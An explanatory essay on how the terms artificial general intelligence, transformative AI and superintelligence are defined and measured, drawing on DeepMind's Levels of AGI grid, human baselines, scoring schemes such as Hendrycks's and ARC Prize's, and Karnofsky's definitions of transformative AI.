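# AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence: how the three categories relate

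## Three terms and three ways to measure AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence are terms for highly advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments use them to set goals, make forecasts and describe dangers, and often treat them as rough synonyms. AGI means AI at least as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that don't need a body. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined this last term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted a word for AI with effects on that scale, whether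 or not it resembled a human mind.

The three terms call for different measurements of a system. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a given task, usually compared with people skilled at it. Impact is the change a system makes, or could make, to the economy, politics or daily life. A chess engine has great depth but almost no breadth, while the steam engine had an enormous impact on the nineteenth century with neither.

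AGI is defined mainly by its generality. It must be able to do most cognitive tasks, but only as well as an ordinary person. Superintelligence must be at least as general, but is defined mainly by how well it performs. Transformative AI is defined by its impact. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this vocabulary circulates, makes the same distinction between terms for what an AI can do and a term for its effects. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms, also separates terms for the form of an advanced system from terms for the social change that follows it.

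The explainer site AISafety.info ranks superintelligence as by far the highest bar of the three. The ranking holds for AGI and superintelligence, since both are measured by generality and performance, and any system that meets the higher standard also meets the lower. Transformative AI has no fixed place in the ranking and is also harder to put on a scale of its own. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous (for example, about how much change to wealth or power is "radical"), and proposes levels of transformation as a remedy. A more detailed scale exists for generality and performance.

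### The Levels of AGI grid

The scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), first posted in 2023 and last revised in September 2025. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that AGI needs both breadth and depth. Its grid has five levels of performance, plus a zero row for things that are not AI, and two columns for generality. The narrow column holds systems built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column holds systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Skill with a robot body would make a system more general, but the grid does not require it.

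| Level | Bar to clear | Narrow examples | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
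| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence |

Older descriptions of the grid call the fourth level "Virtuoso"; the revised paper renamed it.

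A general system's level depends on the minimum performance it achieves across most tasks. A Competent AGI must match or beat half of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Exceptional AGI, which is two levels higher. Two people who agree on what a system can do can therefore disagree about whether it is AGI if they use different definitions.

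Superintelligence is the bottom right-hand cell, the top level of the general column. The word "superhuman" causes confusion because it also describes the cell to the left, narrow superhuman AI, which beats every human at one task or a few. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists, and Stockfish plays chess better than any human. Neither is a superintelligence or even a weak AGI, because neither can do ordinary tasks outside its domain, such as summarising a letter or planning a holiday. Making Stockfish stronger at chess would not make it more general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, also rules out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as superintelligences because each excels in a single domain.

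The only systems in the grid's general column are the leading chatbots of September 2023. Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. That placement is now out of date. By mid-2026, Genewein and colleagues listed among the feats of current AI a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Yet as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 revision of the grid left the chatbots where they were.

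There is also no agreement on where to place their successors. OpenAI declared "the AGI era" when it unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports objections to that claim. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI has yet to arrive, though he now expects it in two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

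The grid has five levels of performance but only two of generality, so a system that can do thirty kinds of task may land in the same column as one that can do three thousand. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality. The objection is fair, and it is stronger because a system's generality depends on the standard of performance required. A system may reach the 50th percentile on nearly every task and the 99th on almost none. A full description would give a curve showing how the share of tasks falls as the standard rises, whereas the grid records one point on that curve.

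### The human baseline

A percentile has meaning only relative to a specified group of people, the human baseline. For every level above Emerging, the grid's baseline is adults who already have the skill in question. For example, an evaluator rating a system's written English compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd's practical reason for this is that employers do not hire people at random, so beating a random person is little evidence of whether a system could do a job.

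The choice of comparison group changes scores a lot. Suppose 1% of adults can read a certain language, and a system reads it as well as the median reader. Compared with skilled adults, the system is at the 50th percentile, which makes it Competent. Compared with all adults, it outperforms the 99% who cannot read the language and half of the 1% who can, which puts it at about the 99.5th percentile and would make it Exceptional.

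Google DeepMind's papers use different human baselines. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to the grid, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would test people and machines under the same conditions on the same tasks, covering ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report a percentile for each. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the "median human" and equate this with Competent AGI, although that level refers to the median skilled adult. For superintelligence, they require a system to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

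They also note that any human baseline changes over time, because people become more capable with better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore fix the baseline. The AI has to beat groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

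In practice the samples are often much worse than any of these. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on whoever was easy to recruit, often students, colleagues or online workers. They want to compare AI with the whole world population instead. On their scale, each level is a fixed multiple harder than the one before. If the multiple is ten, and between 1 and 10 per cent of people could do a task at one level, between 0.1 and 1 per cent could do a task at the next. Because no test data covers the whole world, they use language models to extrapolate from existing data. The extrapolations did well where they could check them against subgroups of real test-takers, but the figures for the whole world remain estimates.

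*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human" is not a definite standard, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and because human skill is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of circumstances. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This is a good argument against proving theorems about human-level AI, but a much weaker one against an evaluator who names the sample, describes the conditions and reports the percentile.

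### Potential and deployment

The grid rates what a system could do if someone used it, which may differ from what it does in practice. Morris and colleagues made this a principle. They argue that a demonstration that a system can perform the required tasks should be enough to call it an AGI, even if nobody ever releases it, because deployment also depends on law, ethics and public acceptance, which are separate from the system's ability. If a definition required AI to have replaced a certain share of workers, and not just to be able to, regulation and employers' staffing decisions could delay when a system counted as AGI.

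The gap can also have more ordinary causes. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as an Expert system because it drew better than most people can, but thought it might be only Competent in practice. Most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work, and a market had emerged in which skilled prompt-writers sold theirs. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues separate cognitive tests, which help explain why a system fails, from trials in the actual workplace, which inform the decision to deploy it and help predict its economic effects.

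Impact can also be potential or actual, and writers switch between the two. Karnofsky's short definition refers to AI that precipitates a great transition, while Todd restates it as AI capable of causing one. A system kept in a laboratory could meet Todd's definition but not Karnofsky's.

### Three systems and five tasks

To see how these choices interact, take three hypothetical systems, A, B and C, each scored on five tasks that stand in for the whole range of cognitive work. Each score is a percentile among skilled adults, and 100 means better than every human. If "most tasks" means three of the five, a system's rating depends on its third-best score, because it reaches that standard on at least three tasks. If "most" means four, the rating depends on the fourth-best score, and if it means all five, on the worst.

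| System | Scores on the five tasks | Third-best | Fourth-best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 40, 5 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 69 |

Like Stockfish, A is superhuman in the narrow column and has no place in the general one. B is a Competent AGI on any reading of "most". C's level depends on how many tasks count as "most". If three of the five are enough, C beats all humans on most tasks and counts as a superintelligence. If four or all five are required, the score that matters is 40 or 5 respectively. Both fall short of the 50th percentile, so C is not even a Competent AGI. Raising the requirement from three tasks to four therefore moves C from the highest level to Emerging at best.

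Morris and colleagues knowingly left the required share of tasks open. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since individual people are not good at everything either. If so, C is not a superintelligence. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab, leans towards a stricter standard. It describes a system's AGI level as a floor of general capability with spikes rising above it. C has three tall spikes and a floor of 5. Burnell and colleagues would report the whole profile and treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.

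*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter also leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

An average would avoid the quota, but it would also rank C above B, because C's strength on three tasks makes up for its near-failure on another. C may well be the better purchase for a firm that can assign C's two bad tasks to people, but the worst scores matter more to anyone who wants to know whether a machine can manage without people.

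The list of tasks matters as much as the quota. Suppose C's three perfect scores are for algebra, geometry and calculus, and a critic argues that these are one task, mathematics. C's scores become 100, 40 and 5, and it no longer reaches the Competent level under a simple-majority quota. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is usually chosen by the party making the claim. The scores may therefore be accurate and still overstate how general the system is. Morris and colleagues proposed a partial safeguard, a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. To refute a claim of AGI at a given level, a critic would then need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. They also asked whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.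 If C's score of 5 is for learning, a compulsory test would keep C out of the general column under any quota.

The scores in the table don't measure impact. Stockfish and AlphaFold are in the same cell of the grid, though Stockfish plays chess and AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists need. Percentiles also leave out what a system costs to run, how many copies its owner can afford and whether the law permits its use. They may not reflect speed either, and Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. If A's single task were a crucial branch of science and B sat unused in a laboratory, A might be transformative while B would not be, even though B is the only one of the three systems that counts as AGI on every reading of "most".

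## The case for AGI as the threshold

People who treat AGI as the threshold that matters would watch System B, which scores only at the 60th percentile on all five tasks, more closely than a machine that is superhuman at one task. A firm can give a general system a new task, such as handling invoices, by changing its instructions, whereas a firm with only a chess engine would have to buy a different program.

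This argument is as old as the term. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper on future arms races, used "artificial general intelligence" for AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge and can take over practically any industrial or military job that needs a human mind, such as managing a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud observed that people, more than materials or machinery, had limited how fast the Cold War powers could build weapons. People tire, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Earlier machines took over part of the work and left the rest to people. A general replacement for the human brain could do all the remaining work, and its makers could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years.

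If that is right, closing the last gaps in a machine's abilities matters more than closing the first ones. A worker who loses a job to a narrow machine can move to work the machine can't do, but a general machine can do that work too. Its uses are also harder to foresee than a chess engine's. Morris and colleagues associate AGI with abilities that its developers did not anticipate, and suggest that learning to acquire new skills could speed a system's progress through their levels. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a single system that could do software development, legal analysis, clinical diagnosis, drug discovery, marketing and engineering. METR defines AGI strictly, reserving the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

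### From Gubrud to Legg and Goertzel

Few AI researchers noticed Gubrud's phrase. Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, arrived at it independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the exchange to about 2002 and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

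Goertzel preferred the phrase to "strong AI" because "strong AI" implied that the chess computer Deep Blue was weak, which seemed rude, and because philosophers already used the term for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the g factor, a single factor that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In the book, an AGI had to understand and control itself to some degree, solve varied problems, and learn to solve problems that were new to it.

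The term AGI was also a criticism of the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says researchers adopted it because they thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, regarded it as a pejorative that dismissed everyone else's work as trivial, and notes that some of those narrow projects later helped the whole field advance.

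Mitchell also describes how the meaning of AGI narrowed, which matters for the argument from substitution. As robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions of AGI dropped physical work. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A machine that meets this standard could manage the mine in Gubrud's example but could not do the digging. To replace people "anywhere", including in physical work, it would have to help build capable robots, a possibility METR raises.

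Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. He added that generality is hard to test because tests are easiest to build for one skill. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg now calls this standard "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies.

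### Work, abilities or learning

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the economically valuable work that a system can do better than people, and one of the company's commitments depends on this definition. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

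Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, and think economic value could be one way to measure it. They doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. Prices also change. Once a machine makes a task cheap, that task becomes a smaller share of valuable work, and people move to tasks the machine does badly. A system that meets the charter's standard for today's jobs might therefore fall short for the jobs people do after it is adopted. OpenAI has also become less definite about AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but doesn't define AGI.

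*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency at them. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this theory from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores, and it has shaped most major intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

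| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, and as of August 2026 the project's website had none for later models. They still show how uneven progress was over those two years. GPT-5 gained seven points on reasoning and six on mathematics, but neither model could store new memories from one day to the next, so users had to describe an ongoing project again each day.

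Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a test of AGI, including the $100 billion figure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. They also leave the specialised know-how of particular jobs out of their tests and do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. These choices make the score a cleaner measure of cognitive ability but a less direct measure of whether a machine can replace workers, which is the main reason for caring about breadth. The researchers accept that other strategically important systems could arrive before AGI, such as an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or one that can attack a power grid.

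ARC Prize, which runs tests based on the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do. This follows Chollet's 2019 argument that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize objects to measuring skill at all, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to score highly on almost any known task. Similarly, two students may get the same exam mark, one after reading a textbook and the other after memorising a million past papers, but only the first has shown much ability to cope with a new syllabus.

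To test this, ARC Prize built hundreds of small game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal, and has to explore to work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. At the launch in March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent, although at least some people could solve each environment. In one environment, only two of the twelve people who tried it finished all the levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

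Burnell and colleagues think earlier tests cover too little of human cognition and compare systems with people too loosely. Their framework for Google DeepMind also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. Independent auditors would check the tasks and results, and the test items would stay private so that developers could not train on them. The framework is still a plan for measurement, and its only profiles are of invented systems. They also say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

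The two ten-part schemes differ on whether to test a model with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search when they test general knowledge. They regard search, and feeding a model huge amounts of text to make up for its lack of lasting memory, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because users deal with the whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is better for judging what work a machine can take over, while testing without tools is more useful for finding out why it fails.

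The same machine can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. A system trained on every existing office job, but unable to learn anything after deployment, could well satisfy OpenAI's charter. Under the Hendrycks scheme it would lose all 10 points for memory storage and could score at most 90. It would fail ARC Prize's definition and score very low on learning in Burnell and colleagues' profile. Part of the case for breadth is that a broad system can cope with work nobody planned for, but this machine would need retraining whenever the work changed.

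### Strengths that hide gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 out of 100, which sounds close to AGI, and still have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) goes further and objects to the arithmetic mean itself, which lets strength in some abilities make up for weakness in others, as when system C's three strengths lifted its average above B's. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires "coherence", meaning adequate ability in every essential area.

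The proposed remedy is a family of averages called generalized means. To calculate one, raise each of the n scores to a power p, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the power:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The lower p is, the more a low score pulls the result down, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

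A system that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of only 30. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which here is 4 ÷ (3/90 + 1/10) = 30. The table compares this profile with an even one and with two ways of improving it by ten points.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
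|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 30 | 10 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100, 90, 90, 10 | 72.5 | 53 | 30 | 10 |
| 90, 90, 90, 20 | 72.5 | 62 | 48 | 20 |

A developer can raise the arithmetic mean by adding the ten points anywhere. Adding them to the weakness raises the harmonic mean by 18 points, while adding them to an existing strength barely changes it.

Fourati's headline score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is about 51 for the uneven profile above. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 (a point above the current Hendrycks figure) to 24. In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series. That result is nearer to 24 than to 58, but it is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 tests a kind of reasoning, not breadth, and percentages on unrelated scales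 can agree by chance.

The exact numbers also depend on arbitrary choices. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, whatever its other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16. A replacement a thousand times as large, still far below one point, would have doubled that figure. The direction of the correction is more convincing than its size, because a machine valued for its ability to do any job loses much of that value if it has a serious gap. The case for breadth therefore favours an average that penalises low scores heavily.

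### Is human intelligence general?

All of these definitions take people as the model of general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects that premise, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that some abilities work against each other. Young children's minds change constantly, which lets them learn quickly and flexibly but also makes them poor long-term planners. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, also disputes the g factor. Lupyan thinks intelligence tests reflect what a culture values at the time, and observes that teenagers now pass calculus courses that were beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but are not necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors.

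Defenders of the term can accept most of this. Goertzel conceded in 2011 that no real intelligence will be totally general, since any system will solve some kinds of problem better than others, but held that some systems are still more general than others. Legg's definition requires only the ability to do the cognitive things that people typically do. That is enough for the argument about substitution, because employers designed their jobs for people. A machine with the human range of abilities could do those jobs, even if that range is a small part of what minds could in principle do. The argument doesn't depend on the g factor either. If human intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, a machine with the same bundle could still take the jobs.

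But "the human range" can mean what one person can do or what people can do together. A typical adult can't audit a bank, read an X-ray or translate Finnish. An economy can do all three because different people trained for each, and because most people could have trained for something else. A machine with only the present skills of a typical adult would meet Legg's minimal standard, yet it could replace very few specialists. To replace people across the economy, it would need either the human ability to learn a new trade or the skills of experts in nearly every field. The first is close to what Chollet wants to measure. The second is METR's definition, and is more than any person has. The case for breadth is therefore much stronger for these demanding versions of AGI than for the common definition based on a typical human.

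Gubrud predicted in the 1997 paper that AI would develop in forms only roughly like the human mind and would bypass human equivalence. Gubrud thought even a faithful copy of human intelligence would probably surpass people, because it could work without rest or distraction and would have direct access to databases and fast calculation.

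## The case for transformative AI as the threshold

If AI can bypass human equivalence, as Gubrud predicted, a threshold based on human abilities may be the wrong one to watch. Karnofsky reached a similar view in 2016 while considering what to fund. Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. It also practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes, so Karnofsky looked for the most extreme effect a development could have, even an unlikely one. The most extreme effect of a change in US policy might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky thought the right comparison was the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

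A funder asking that question has little reason to care whether a machine resembles a human mind. Karnofsky left open whether transformative AI would have consciousness, emotions or even most human abilities, as long as it could bring about major changes in the world. It could do so by outperforming people in a wide range of jobs, or by speeding up a single field of science so much that a world-changing technology arrived early. The second route would not require broad abilities.

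The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the term to organise its grants. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10–30 million for work on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI". It covers research and policy work on AI's effects, especially in poorer countries, but not new AI tools.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

The short definition, which requires a transition on the scale of those two revolutions, leaves so much to judgement that Karnofsky added a longer one. An AI satisfies it by meeting any of three conditions:

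- AI systems can perform, unaided, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

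An AI system could meet the second condition on jobs but not on wages, or the reverse. Suppose the world had 100 workers, of whom 60 farmed for $10 a day and 40 worked in offices for $50. The farmers would hold 60 per cent of the jobs but earn only $600 of the $2,600 paid each day, or 23 per cent. An AI that could do all the office work would therefore qualify only on wages, and robots that could do all the farming would qualify only on jobs.

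The date in the condition matters too. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks that people did in 1800. People moved to new tasks, so a test based on the share of current tasks keeps shifting. Karnofsky avoided this by using a fixed list of tasks from 2016.

Karnofsky thought AI that met the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, but neither strictly implies the other. An AI that could do most of the world's work might stay in a laboratory and never cause a transition. Conversely, if an AI helped physicists design a fusion reactor and the resulting cheap energy transformed the economy, the AI would arguably have precipitated the transition. But it would fail the longer definition's condition about science if it could not have designed the reactor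 without the physicists. That is awkward because one of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI is a system that merely accelerates progress in important areas of science.

### Would AGI count?

Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be a mostly less restrictive category than AGI or superintelligence. Either of those could probably do the work that earns most of the world's wages, which would meet the second condition and likely lead to a great transition. But a system could be transformative without being either, because strength in a few domains could be enough to have an enormous effect. Someone watching only for AGI could miss such a system. Karnofsky's examples include AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and AI that interprets surveillance data with far less human labour.

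Karnofsky claimed only that AGI would probably qualify as transformative, and the claim is weaker for some kinds of AGI than for others. A machine with only a typical adult's skills might not be able to do the work that accounts for half the world's wages. A machine with every human skill would also fail the second condition if it cost ten times as much as the people it replaced.

Some economists reverse the order. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes Karnofsky's short definition but sets its own bar for transformative AI, somewhat above AGI. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and that would therefore fully automate human labour "if implemented". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same definition because such AI could substitute for human cognitive work,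 not just complement it. The definition suits the study of an economy that no longer needs workers, but it excludes AI that transforms the world through one science. Including such AI was much of Karnofsky's reason for having a separate category.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek set a still higher threshold in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". This would be millions of systems at least as good as the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which is close to superintelligence. They also report a finding by the economist Ben Jones that counts against Karnofsky's narrow route. Physical experiments and regulatory approval limit the pace of innovation however capable the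 AI is, so covering many tasks matters more than excelling at a few.

Another argument for watching AI's effects is that their order matters. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that early changes could alter who holds power, and what tools people have, by the time AGI appears. AI might first speed up the whole economy, making some people immensely rich and putting many others out of work, so that different groups would be in government when AGI arrived. Or it might first improve how people find information and coordinate, which would leave them better prepared.

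Forethought also considers the opposite scenario, in which AI changes little until a sudden breakthrough produces superintelligence. Concentrating on AGI would then make sense. But Forethought thinks this scenario gets too much attention, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current systems already seem close to the kind that could power important changes. Its argument for focusing on early effects therefore depends on a forecast that AI will change the world substantially before AGI, while Karnofsky's requires only a reasonable chance that it will.

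### One term for changes of different sizes

In Open Philanthropy's experience, most people who encountered its definition of transformative AI misunderstood it. They had heard that AI might bring a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale of change it meant, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars or the second industrial revolution, which brought electricity.

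Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found writers using the term for changes on both scales. Like Karnofsky, they wanted a category that did not assume human-like AI, but they thought it needed subdividing. They regard a change as transformative if it is practically irreversible. The QWERTY keyboard is a trivial example of such lock-in, since it was patented in 1878 and is still standard even though many people now think its layout is poor. Transformative changes vary in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their period). The paper first divided transformative AI into two levels, and its revised version, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, has three.

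| Level | Potential change | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Drone swarms, AI surveillance |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making in many industries |
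| Radically transformative | Equally broad, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that can do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's transformative AI is on the top level, but the middle level has the same name and refers to a much smaller change. One person may therefore be right that transformative AI has arrived, meaning a change like electricity, while another may be right that it hasn't, meaning a change like the industrial revolution.

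The boundaries between levels are also uncertain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put surveillance at the lowest level, though they concede that it could have much wider effects if it made authoritarian rule durable. Karnofsky lists it as a possible driver of the largest kind of change. Its level therefore depends partly on how governments use it.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used a looser definition for a survey of AI researchers. They counted AI as transformative if it significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems could qualify, and the change need not match the industrial revolution. But they didn't use the term with respondents, and instead asked when AI would be able to do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as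 a typical human. The answers are therefore forecasts of when AI could do this work, rather than when it would replace people.

The share of tasks that AI can do is also different from the share of work it can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. They define human tasks as all the "unique" tasks that people are paid to do. If each unique task counts once, driving a lorry, which employs millions of people, has the same weight as tuning a harp. Karnofsky avoids this problem by using wages, as does a test that *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes to Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes Mann's test for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. By this standard, transformative AI arrives when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

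Others define the threshold by economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a tenfold acceleration in growth as a common standard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put this at 30 per cent a year or more. An economy growing at 30 per cent doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the same economists later chose a lower threshold of at least three to five times the historical average growth in total-factor productivity, which is the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

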